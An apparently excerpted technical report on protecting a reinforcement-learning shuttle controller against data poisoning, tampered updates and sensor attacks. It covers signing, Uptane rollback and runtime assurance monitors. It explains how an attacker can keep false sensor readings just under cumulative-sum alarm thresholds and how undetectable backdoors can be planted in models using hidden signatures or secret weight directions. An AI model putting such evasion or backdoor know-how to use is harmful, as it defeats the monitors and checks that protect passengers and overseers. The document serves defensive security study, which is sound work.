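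Nine drives may be a tiny share of the data, however. If each of the 50 groups contains 100 drives, the certificate covers less than 0.2% of the 5,000 total. Using more groups usually lets the certificate cover more poisoned drives, but it leaves each policy less data to learn from. The method wouldn't work for the Interstate 24 speed controller, which has only four training trajectories.

Wu and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on a simulated highway. They also counted votes over several recent observations instead of one. This helped in Freeway, where the right action tends to stay the same between steps, but often gave worse results in the other two tasks, where the right action changes more quickly. Besides certifying single actions, COPA can certify a minimum total reward by searching every sequence of actions that the poisoning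 could cause. That search requires an environment without randomness, so it can't be used for real traffic.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the separate groups with noise. Its training procedure uses differential privacy, a technique that adds carefully measured random noise to each weight update so that no single record can have much influence on the result. The policy's expected return J after poisoning then has a lower limit:

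J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) × [J(clean) − bδ]

Here b is the largest possible return, δ is a small allowance for failure, and ε measures how much the poisoned records can influence training. More noise lowers ε, and more poisoned records raise it. If δ is negligible, an ε of 0.1 guarantees about 90% of the clean return and an ε of 0.69 guarantees half. This limit also applies to random environments and to continuous actions such as acceleration, but the paper's guarantee for individual actions requires a fixed list of actions.

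The noise lowers performance even when nobody has poisoned the data. The table shows the paper's results for the DQN learning algorithm, using the noise levels at which the new method scores about the same as COPA. The last column gives the average number of trajectories that can be altered without changing the agent's action.

| Game | Method | Score on clean data | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
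| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | none certified |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Multi-level certificate | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | none certified |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Multi-level certificate | 320.8 | 7.6 |

The new method is far ahead in Freeway but only slightly ahead in Breakout. More noise would raise the Breakout figure but lower the score. With another algorithm, C51, the highest noise level cut the score from 389 to 103.

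The paper also reports that poisoning 7% of the trajectories would reduce performance in Freeway by no more than half, whereas COPA gives the same guarantee for only 0.008%. The 7% is about 70 of the 976 trajectories, but 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the COPA figure is questionable. A guarantee of half the normal return would also give a shuttle passenger little assurance of safety.

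Both certificates assume that the training algorithm is intact, and Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on theirs otherwise. An infected library like TrojanentRL's could corrupt all 50 policies at once. The certificates for individual actions guarantee only that the policy will act as it would have without the poison, so they still hold if the clean policy would have hit the van anyway.

### Rebuilding and testing the finished policy

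A second team can check for tampering on the training servers by retraining the policy on separate machines with the same data and code. This may not take long, since a small policy like the Interstate 24 controller trains in hours. But training involves random choices, and processors can round numbers differently, so two untampered runs may produce different weights. Unless the teams control every source of randomness and get identical files, they can only compare how the two policies behave, which is unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

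Acceptance tests should cover the complete package, not just the weights. The supplier could feed 10,000 recorded observations through the package and compare the accelerations with those the training system produced from the same data. If someone has changed the maximum gap in the scaling file from 100 metres to 90, many of the results will differ, even though the shuttle might still pass a braking test. The comparison can't reveal a fault that the policy learned in training, because both sets of results would contain it.

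### What a signature proves

The supplier signs the package after it passes its tests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) describes a standard signing format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in 2025. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the package, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest.

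Because one signature covers the weights, configuration and other files together, an attacker can't combine March's weights with April's scaling values, even if both files are genuine. The manifest protects only the files it lists, so the shuttle should also reject any package that contains unlisted files.

The signature is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the key. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, proposes certificates that last just long enough to sign one model and that identify the developer or automated process responsible. A public log records each signature, so an insider can't secretly release a model in the company's name if someone reads the log. Sigstore describes trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step, and Maruseac and colleagues list training-data records as planned work. The operator therefore can't yet use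 a valid signature in this format to find out what data the policy learned from.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, since an insider could alter it before publication. A second signature at publication can confirm that the release was authorised. CoSAI also recommends checking signatures as close as possible to the moment of use, ideally just before the computer loads the model into memory. This check would detect files swapped in the depot, but not an attack like InfRLhammer, which changes the weights after loading.

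A poisoned policy can still have a valid signature. CoSAI notes that signing does not in itself guarantee performance or robustness, although a supplier can add signed claims about both, such as a test score.

### How Uptane delivers an update

Signing alone doesn't stop the delivery attacks described earlier, which use genuine but old or incompatible files. Kuppusamy and colleagues designed Uptane to resist these attacks on cars, and it is now an open standard. The Uptane deployment guide explains how to divide the update service between two repositories.

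The image repository holds all the approved files. The people who manage it sign its lists of approved files with offline keys, which they keep where the repository's computers can't reach them, for example on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The guide suggests requiring signatures from three of four keys for the main list, so that one stolen key isn't enough to sign it.

The director repository selects the files each vehicle should install. It must respond to vehicles at any time, so an automated process signs its instructions with online keys. An intruder who takes over the director can use these keys immediately. Requiring several online keys wouldn't help, because the intruder would have them all. Offline keys still protect the director's root file, which lists the keys vehicles should trust.

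Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, set out the update process in detail. In outline:

1. The vehicle's main computer sends the director a signed list of the software already installed.
2. The director checks this list, chooses a compatible set of new files, and signs instructions for that vehicle.
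3. The main computer checks the director's instructions and the image repository's list, and stops if they disagree.
4. It downloads the files and compares their hashes with the approved ones.
5. It passes the files to the vehicle's other computers, which make their own checks, install the files and send back signed reports.

The disagreement check in step 3 prevents an intruder who controls only the director from introducing new software, but the intruder can still choose among files that people have approved with offline keys.

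Vehicles also need to reject outdated files. Each signed list has a version number and an expiry date, and a computer should refuse a list that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one. Each software file also has a release counter, which must not go down. The guide suggests that the director's routine lists expire after about a day, which limits how long an attacker can pass off an old update as the latest.

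The main computer must make all these checks, which the guide calls full verification. Simpler computers may use partial verification, in which they check only the director's list of files, so an attacker inside the vehicle's network may need only the director's online keys to install malicious software on them. A shuttle's main driving computer is probably powerful enough for full verification. But the scaling values might be stored on a small computer next to the radar, where an attacker could change what the policy receives without changing the policy's own files.

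Uptane isn't designed to detect a bad policy that the supplier has approved. Version 1.1.0 of the standard added "malware embedded in a trusted package" to its list of exclusions, according to its changelog (Uptane, 2021). A poisoned policy isn't malware in the usual sense, but it would also pass Uptane's checks if it came in a trusted package.

### Weaknesses in the design

Lorch and colleagues built a mathematical model of Uptane 2.1 and used software to search it for attacks. They considered eight security properties and nine levels of attacker access, and focused on computers that use partial verification. They found five known attacks and six new vulnerabilities.

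The standard was unclear about whether a vehicle's computers should stop an update when an attacker blocks the message that gives them the time, which makes the freeze attack described earlier easier. Under the deployment guide, the main computer should continue without a new time, but another part of the guide requires computers to stop and report an error.

Lorch and colleagues note that none of their attacks requires the image repository's offline keys, which supports the decision to keep those keys separate from the director's online keys.

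Some of the new attacks had less obvious effects. For example, an attacker can resend an old list of a vehicle's installed software, and the director then chooses the next update for software the vehicle no longer has. Version 2.1 includes a fix for this, but the freeze attack was still unresolved when the paper appeared.

The search found no attack in 20 combinations of property and attacker. It proved that no attack was possible in the model for 14 of them, and ran out of time on the other six. These results are about the design. Lorch and colleagues knew of no complete, freely available implementation to test, and a real system could have other faults or extra protections.

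### Releasing to a few vehicles first

The Uptane guide recommends testing each update on reserved vehicles before releasing it to the rest. Suppose the shuttle operator installs the new policy on five of its 100 shuttles for two weeks. At 20 trips a day each, they make 1,400 trips. If a fault occurs on one trip in 500, the probability that the trial misses it is

0.998¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 6%

For the earlier example of a backdoor triggered by chance on one trip in 10,000, the probability is about 87%. If the attacker triggers the backdoor deliberately, the trial may reveal nothing, because the attacker can wait until all 100 shuttles have the update.

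A staged release also delays good updates. If the April policy removes a known backdoor, the other 95 shuttles will keep it for two more weeks. The operator might reasonably shorten the trial for an urgent fix, although a shorter trial would also help an attacker who has corrupted the fix.

### Going back to an older version

If the April policy turns out to brake too late in the rain and the supplier tries to restore the March policy, the shuttles will reject it, because the rule that stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version also applies to the supplier.

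One way around this, according to the guide, is never to raise the release counters. A vehicle accepts a file whose counter equals the current one, so the director can then choose any earlier version. An intruder who has taken over the director can also do this, and can choose versions with known backdoors. The risk is greater if the supplier also stops raising the version numbers on its signed lists and omits the file counters. Lorch and colleagues found that an attacker could then roll back a partially verifying computer without any stolen keys.

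As a compromise, the supplier could raise the counter only when an earlier version becomes unsafe. March and April would both have counter 7, so the supplier could switch between them. If the supplier later found a backdoor in March, it would give the next release counter 8, and shuttles that installed it would refuse both older versions. Until a shuttle installed that release, an intruder in the director could also switch it between March and April.

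The safest method is probably to re-release the March policy as a new version. The supplier packages the March weights with their matching scaling values and configuration, tests the package with the vehicle's current software, and signs it with a higher counter than April's. The shuttles then accept it as an update and reject the April version. This requires the people with the offline keys, so it takes longer than an automatic rollback. The supplier could save time by preparing and signing such a package whenever it releases a new policy. An attacker who obtained the package could only use it to install a policy that the supplier already considered safe.

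Rolling back to an older policy helps only if that policy is clean. If the supplier finds in June that a recording it added in February was poisoned, every policy trained since February is suspect. Provenance records would show which policies were trained on the recording, and the last one trained without it might be January's.

The supplier then has to retrain without the poisoned data or any infected library. COPA's groups could make this much quicker, because removing one drive affects only the policy trained on that drive's group. The supplier would have to retrain one policy instead of 50.

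Recovery is hardest after someone has stolen signing keys. The Uptane guide recommends using the offline root keys to replace the stolen ones, and restoring the image repository from an offline backup if that repository's keys were stolen. It also recommends bringing the affected vehicles in for inspection and manual updates. Partially verifying computers can't securely replace their keys over the air, and without special hardware it is hard to be sure that a remote update has removed an attacker's software.

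## Which controls protect observations at runtime?

A shuttle can run an authentic policy and still hit a van because its gap reading is wrong. Engineers can protect observations in four layers: authenticate the data on its way to the policy, compare several sensors, watch for readings that don't fit the shuttle's motion, and train the policy to tolerate the remaining errors. As a fallback, they can add runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified monitor overrides the policy when the shuttle nears an unsafe state.

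### Authenticating messages and signals

A radar can compute a short code from each reading, the time and a secret key it shares with the driving computer, then attach the code to the message. The computer recomputes the code and discards the message if the codes differ. An intruder on the shuttle's internal network doesn't have the key, so an altered gap reading fails the check.

A code that covers both the reading and its timestamp helps against delayed readings like those in Xiong and Chang's experiments. If the code covered only the reading, an old reading would still match. With the timestamp covered, the attacker can't change it without invalidating the code, so the computer can reject readings that arrive late.

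Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system similarly adds cryptographic proof of origin to its navigation messages, so a receiver that checks it can reject forged messages. But the receiver also uses the signals' arrival times to calculate its position. An attacker can record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them elsewhere, and the receiver may then calculate the position of the recording antenna instead of its own.

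Authentication shows which sensor sent a reading and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether someone manipulated the scene the sensor measured. If someone paints a misleading pattern on the road, a camera photographs it correctly and attaches a valid authentication code to the picture.

### Comparing several sensors

Suppose a shuttle has three sensors measuring a gap of 12 metres. The radar reads 11.9, the camera 12.2 and the lidar, which is under attack, 20. The median is 12.2. With only one false reading, the median lies between the two genuine readings, however large the error. If the attacker also makes the camera read 20, the median becomes 20 and the radar, the only sensor not under attack, looks like the faulty one.

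A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its sensor readings over time. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a system k-sparse observable if it stays observable after any k sensors are removed. When up to k sensors are under attack and the others have no noise, the state can be recovered exactly if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable.

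The factor of two is needed because two different states might each explain all the readings except those from k sensors. Removing both groups of suspect sensors, at most 2k in total, leaves sensors whose readings fit both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

When every sensor measures the gap directly, one remaining sensor is enough, so the shuttle needs 2k + 1 sensors to survive attacks on k of them, which means three for one attack and five for two. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) points out that recovery is impossible once an attacker controls half of the sensors. If a shuttle has two sensors that read 12 and 20 metres, it can detect that one is wrong but can't tell which. It could act on the shorter gap to be safe, but an attacker could then make it brake at any time.

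Redundant sensors protect a vehicle's observations only if enough of them work at the distance in question and measure the quantity under attack. According to Demontis and colleagues, lidar and radar reach about 200 metres, while cameras typically cover up to 100. A shuttle with one of each can outvote a false reading at 12 metres but not at 150, where only the lidar and radar are in range. Wheel-speed sensors show how far a shuttle has moved but not where it started, so a shuttle with one satellite receiver and four wheel sensors can't recover its position if the receiver is fed a false signal. It could estimate its position from the last trusted one for a while, but the error would grow.

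Sensors of the same type may also fail together. Three satellite receivers on one roof all pick up the same spoofed signal, so a single transmitter can corrupt the median of their readings.

### Detecting readings that don't fit

A detector predicts the next reading from a model of the vehicle's motion and compares the prediction with the actual reading. The difference is the residual. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever one residual is too large, but an attacker can get around it with many smaller errors. A cumulative-sum test adds the residuals up:

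S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |residual| − b)

S starts at zero and stays near zero in normal driving because the allowance b is slightly larger than the usual noise. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses the same kind of test and resets the sum to zero after each alarm.

Suppose b is 0.5 metres and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 3. A steady residual of 1.3 adds 0.8 to S at each step, so S reaches 3.2 at the fourth step and triggers the alarm. A steady residual of 0.4 never triggers it, because S stays at zero.

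Errors of 0.4 metres can still be dangerous if they add up. If the detector bases each prediction on the previous reading, an attacker can lengthen the reported gap by 0.4 metres at every step. After 20 steps, or two seconds, a gap of 12 metres reads as 20.

An attacker who knows the settings can do this faster. An error of 3.5 metres in the first step brings S to exactly 3, which isn't enough for an alarm, and errors of 0.5 metres then keep it there. The reading is off by 8 metres after ten steps. The cumulative test still helps, because a simple test with a threshold of 3 metres would allow the same error in three steps. These figures ignore sensor noise, which would slightly reduce the error an attacker could add without causing an alarm.

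*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check on whether the residuals look random. Ordinary noise makes some readings too high and others too low, but this attacker always pushes them in the same direction. The check forces the attacker to mix in residuals of the opposite sign. The attacker's best remaining strategy is to push up to the alarm threshold as often as possible and keep the opposite residuals very small, so the check limits the attack but doesn't prevent it.

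Operators can't simply make the test stricter, because of false alarms. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) gives the relationship:

false-alarm rate = 1 / average number of steps between false alarms

At ten steps per second, a test that averages 10,000 steps between false alarms would interrupt each shuttle about every 17 minutes. One false alarm per eight-hour day would require an average of 288,000 steps, and a fleet of 100 shuttles would still have about 100 a day. Raising b or the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets larger manipulations go undetected. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) therefore recommends setting the threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate, then calculating how far an attacker could push the system without raising an alarm.

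### Training policies to tolerate errors

An error that gets past the detector does less harm if the policy barely reacts to it. In adversarial training, developers disturb the observations during training so that the policy learns to cope. This often works for image classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that the simple version made reinforcement-learning training unstable or left the policy almost as vulnerable as before.

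They proposed a regulariser instead, which is a penalty added to the training objective. In simplified form, training maximises

expected return − κ × Σ max ‖π(o′) − π(s)‖²

The sum covers the states visited in training. For each state s, the penalty depends on the largest change in action that any permitted false observation o′ could cause. κ weights the penalty against the return. For example, if a false gap reading within the limit could change hard braking to coasting, the penalty would be large, and training would favour a policy whose actions change more gradually with the reading.

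The table shows average returns for three simulated robots. "Attack" is the most damaging of five attacks, and the adversarial training used disturbed observations in half the steps.

| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack | Attack | Adversarial training: no attack | Attack | Regulariser: no attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 174 | 42 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
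| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The regulariser did not reduce normal performance in any of the three tasks, and it raised return in Humanoid by about a quarter. Under attack, the regularised agents kept 92% of their return in Humanoid but still lost 60% in Hopper. Zhang and colleagues published a stronger, learned attacker the following year, so worst-case returns are probably lower than these five attacks suggest.

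The attacks were also small, with a limit of 0.075 on rescaled observations in Hopper and Humanoid. On the shuttle's scale, where gaps of 0 to 100 metres become −1 to 1, that limit would allow an error of 3.75 metres, less than half the 8-metre error in the earlier examples. A policy that ignored 8-metre errors would also have to ignore real 8-metre differences, which would be unsafe at close range.

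Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state under the strongest attack, because doing better in one state can require doing worse in another. Developers would then have to decide which states matter most, such as those with a pedestrian nearby.

**Training against a learned attacker.** In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues alternate between training an attacker against the current policy and training the policy against that attacker. This exposes the policy to attacks that adapt to its weaknesses, but it requires training a second network. The method does not prove that the policy is safe, and a different attacker might still find a weakness, as Gleave and colleagues saw with their adversarial opponents, described earlier.

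**Filtering observations.** Some defences leave the policy unchanged and process each observation before the policy receives it. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) compared seven of these in *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark that covers 192 combinations of attack and defence in a lunar-landing task and a simulated highway. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop. Averaging the last three observations worked consistently well.

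Filters can harm normal driving because they discard real information. One defence in the benchmark rounds each value to 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels. For gaps of 0 to 100 metres, those levels would be almost 7 metres apart. Averaging does less harm. If the gap shrinks from 14 to 13 to 12 metres, the average is 13, so the policy reacts as though the van were a metre further away than it is.

The benchmark may also overstate how well averaging works. It computes the most damaging change for the policy alone and applies the averaging filter afterwards. An attacker who knew about the filter could repeat the same false reading for three steps, making the average equal the false value. Mohan and colleagues conclude from earlier research that no defence works well everywhere.

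### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Test results can't rule out a better attack, but a certificate can, up to a stated size. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), who later developed COPA, certify individual actions in *CROP*. At each step, the system adds random noise to the observation many times, averages the network's estimates of each action's value, and chooses the action with the highest average. Because the average changes only gradually with the observation, small errors can't change the choice. The guaranteed radius is

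r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and v₁ and v₂ are the average values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose braking has a value of 0.8, coasting has a value of 0.6, and the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 1 metre. The radius is then 0.29 metres, so no smaller error can stop the shuttle from braking. Covering an error of 8 metres with the same values would require noise with a standard deviation of about 27 metres. The policy could then hardly distinguish a near van from a distant one, so the two values would move closer together and shrink the radius.

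Wu and colleagues tested policies from nine training methods. The video game Freeway tolerated noise with σ up to 1, whereas Pong generally needed σ between 0.01 and 0.03. Zhang and colleagues' regulariser produced the best certificates for actions in Pong, but even there the guarantees for total reward covered only small attacks. Some policies that scored the same under a test attack had very different certificates, so the score alone was a poor guide to what a stronger attacker might do.

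A certificate for each action is stricter than it needs to be, since one wrong action may do no harm. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) certify the whole episode instead, in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy adds fresh random noise to each observation once, so it needs no extra network evaluations. The attacker has a total budget B for the episode:

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + …) ≤ B

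where ε₁ is the size of the error in the first step, and so on. The attacker can spread the budget evenly or save it for critical moments, and can adapt to everything that has happened so far. If the policy succeeds with probability p without an attack, then under attack

probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Suppose a shuttle with 1 metre of noise completes 99% of its trips safely. An attacker who shifts every gap reading by 0.1 metres for 100 steps uses a budget of 1 metre, and the guarantee falls to 91%. If the attack continues for 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes, the budget is 10 metres and the guarantee is practically zero. A single false reading of 20 metres instead of 12 also reduces the guarantee to practically zero.

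Kumar and colleagues proved that this limit is the best possible without further assumptions about the task. In a pole-balancing task and a single round of Pong, the guaranteed performance of their policies was higher than the actual performance of undefended policies under attack. In a full game of Pong, however, the certificates did not scale with the length of the game. The smoothed policies did much better under attack than the certificates guaranteed, possibly only because the attacks were weak.

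The noise also lowers normal performance. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which derives other bounds for the same kind of policy, found that more noise made policies more robust but too much reduced their reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) deals with policies that aim to avoid rare, very bad outcomes as well as do well on average, which is closer to what a shuttle operator needs.

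### Overriding the policy

Runtime assurance doesn't require the policy to be safe. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor lets the learned policy drive as long as a simple, verified backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe, and switches to the backup just before that stops being true. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers don't have to verify the monitor and backup again when the main controller changes. That would suit a shuttle whose policy changes every month.

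The monitor has to distinguish between a vehicle that hasn't crashed and one that can still avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. For a shuttle behind a stopped van, the safety margin is

h = gap − v²/(2a)

where v is the shuttle's speed and a is its maximum braking. The switching rule is then

if h ≤ ε, use the backup; otherwise, use the policy's action

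At 10 metres per second with braking of 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs 16.7 metres to stop. With ε set at 2 metres, the backup takes over when the gap falls to 18.7 metres. The extra 2 metres cover some small errors and the metre the shuttle travels between decisions.

Like the Interstate 24 failsafe, this monitor fails if it relies on the same manipulated sensor as the policy. Suppose the radar reads 8 metres too long. The monitor starts braking at a measured gap of 18.7 metres, when the true gap is 10.7 metres. The shuttle then hits the van at 6 metres per second, even though the monitor, switch and backup all work as verified. Setting ε at 10 metres would prevent this crash, but the shuttle would brake for a stopped vehicle nearly 27 metres ahead, which would be a nuisance in town traffic.

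Giving the monitor a separate sensor would be better, preferably one of a different type. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering work, cites experience from nuclear power plants, where the main concern is a software fault that affects every identical copy at once, and the established defence is to use different designs. For the shuttle, a second radar of the same model might accept the same false signal, but a camera and lidar probably would not.

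*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex, provided the learned controller stays in control only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. One of those assumptions is that the gap reading is trustworthy, so the detector's alarm should also be able to trigger the backup, even when the reported gap looks safe.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft from ASTM International, follows the same approach. It describes how to keep an aircraft within safe limits when one of its functions is too complex to verify by the usual methods. A safety monitor watches the complex function, and a switch can transfer control to a recovery function.

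### Runtime assurance in flight

The F-16 fighter jet carries one of the best-known systems of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

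The system predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and acts when that path comes too close to the terrain. To decide how late the system could act, engineers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers then set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

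The 2016 rescue shows that a simple backup can take over from an unreliable controller in time, but that controller was a human and nobody was attacking the sensors. The evidence for learned controllers is weaker. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with runtime checks. In simulation, this design prevented collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

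Auto GCAS also checks its own inputs, because a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. If it finds a fault in a system it depends on, it does not start an automatic recovery. This is sensible when faults are accidental and a pilot is on board. But on a driverless shuttle, an attacker could disable the protection by making a sensor look faulty, so a sensor fault should bring the shuttle to a safe state instead.

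### Choosing a safe state

The backup must be able to put the vehicle in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can usually stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Stopping suits a shuttle because it can brake without knowing the gap or its own position. Pulling over to the kerb first might be safer in fast traffic, but the shuttle would have to detect the kerb and any cyclists with sensors that may be under attack.

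Stopping the shuttle isn't always safe. It could stop on a level crossing, or so suddenly that a lorry hits it from behind. One of Hobbs and colleagues' design requirements is that a recovery must not cause a different hazard. The operator could mark crossings and tunnels on the fixed route as places where the shuttle should keep moving slowly, but the shuttle would need reliable position data to detect when it was in one.

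The operator also has to decide when the policy gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the state looks safe, so an attacker who turns a false signal on and off could make the shuttle brake and accelerate repeatedly. A latched system waits for a set condition, such as approval from a remote operator. Latching is safer after a suspected attack, but it lets someone with a cheap transmitter strand a shuttle and its passengers until the remote operator responds.

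## Does protection against one threat help against the other?

Suppose a shuttle's policy brakes whenever the observed distance to an obstacle is below 20 metres, and an obstacle is 10 metres ahead. If an attacker adds 15 metres to the radar reading, the policy observes 25 metres and doesn't brake. The signature on the policy file is still valid because the attacker hasn't changed the file. If an attacker instead changes the threshold in the file from 20 metres to 5, the policy correctly observes 10 metres and still doesn't brake. Comparing the radar with a camera would show no discrepancy. In both cases, the shuttle starts to brake only when the true distance is under 5 metres.

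The altered policy is also stable. With the obstacle at 10 metres, any sensor error under 5 metres leaves the reading above the new threshold, so the policy keeps coasting. A robustness certificate could correctly guarantee that no error under 5 metres changes this action, even though the action is wrong. If an attacker set the threshold to zero, the policy would never brake, whatever the radar reading. Its certificate would then cover larger errors than the certificate for the approved policy, which an error of 10 metres can stop from braking.

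Combining the two controls helps somewhat. If the supplier computes the certificate for the approved policy and signs both together, a shuttle that rejects altered files can confirm that the certificate applies to the policy it is running. This would reveal a threshold changed after signing, but it would not help with the 15-metre error.

Certificates against poisoning have a similar gap. COPA, the voting defence described earlier, can guarantee that a few poisoned drives don't change the action for a given observation, but it doesn't guarantee that the observation is true. If the observation is a false reading of 25 metres, COPA guarantees the action for that reading, which is to coast.

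### Backdoors that pass for robustness

An inspector could find the altered threshold by testing the policy at 10 metres. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can plant faults that no practical test will find. They studied classifiers that give one of two answers, +1 or −1. The attacker trains the classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input x into an input x′ that reverses the answer:

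h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), with x′ close to x

Here h̃ is the backdoored classifier. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h.

An attacker can use digital signatures, the same tool that protects updates, to hide a backdoor in a classifier. The attacker adds a component that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. A tester who can't forge signatures can't find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The method works on any classifier and needs no training data. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which is a standard assumption in cryptography. However, someone who examines the weights or code might notice the signature check.

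Another construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosine functions, whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Moving an input in that direction reverses the sign of every cosine, and so reverses the answer. Detecting that the weights contain such a direction would be as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of that problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

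In this second construction, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who demanded proof that the supplier had run the right algorithm on the right data would still receive a backdoored classifier, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

The result limits how well efficient programs can certify robustness. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, which are inputs that a small change has pushed to the wrong answer. An attacker who can undetectably backdoor this method gets a classifier that looks just as robust but has an adversarial example close to every input. An efficient program that certifies only robust classifiers must reject the backdoored ones. It must also reject almost all the honest ones, even though they are robust, because otherwise its verdicts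 would distinguish the two, contradicting the proof that the backdoor is undetectable.

The hidden changes can also be much smaller than those in natural adversarial examples. For an input of d numbers, natural adversarial examples need changes of about √d, while planted ones need changes of about d^ε, where the attacker can choose a small ε. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.25, the planted change is about 10 and the natural one about 100, ignoring constant factors.

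Smoothing avoids the problem because it changes the classifier before certifying it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that averaging a classifier's answers over random noise removes any adversarial example, planted or natural, that relies on a change much smaller than the noise. This runtime defence therefore also helps against a malicious supplier. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that is triggered by a larger change. Smoothing also can't repair a fault that covers a wide range of inputs. If the shuttle adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres to a reading of 10 metres, the result falls below the altered 5-metre threshold less than 1% of the time, so the averaged policy still coasts.

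Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it.

These proofs are about classifiers, and the fully hidden construction covers only networks simpler than the Interstate 24 controller. An input of a dozen speeds and gaps probably also has little room for a hidden signature, unlike a camera image.

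### Does adversarial training make backdoors easier to plant?

Most experiments on this question also use image classifiers. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) added a small trigger to 5% of the training images without changing their labels. If the trigger was meant to make the classifier answer "7", they added it only to images of sevens. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). "Robust accuracy" is the share of deliberately disturbed images that the classifier still gets right.

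| Dataset | Ordinary training: robust accuracy | Backdoor success | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 17.2% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 64.1% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Adversarial training made the backdoor more effective on all three datasets. It even made a one-pixel trigger work 57% of the time on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10.

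Certified training also made a backdoor more effective. When Weng and colleagues trained on MNIST with a method that certified 84.1% of test images against small disturbances, the backdoor's success rate rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. As with the altered braking threshold, a certificate of stability did not rule out planted behaviour.

Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a classifier rely on bold features rather than faint, fragile details. A trigger is a bold feature that always appears with the same label, so the classifier learns it easily.

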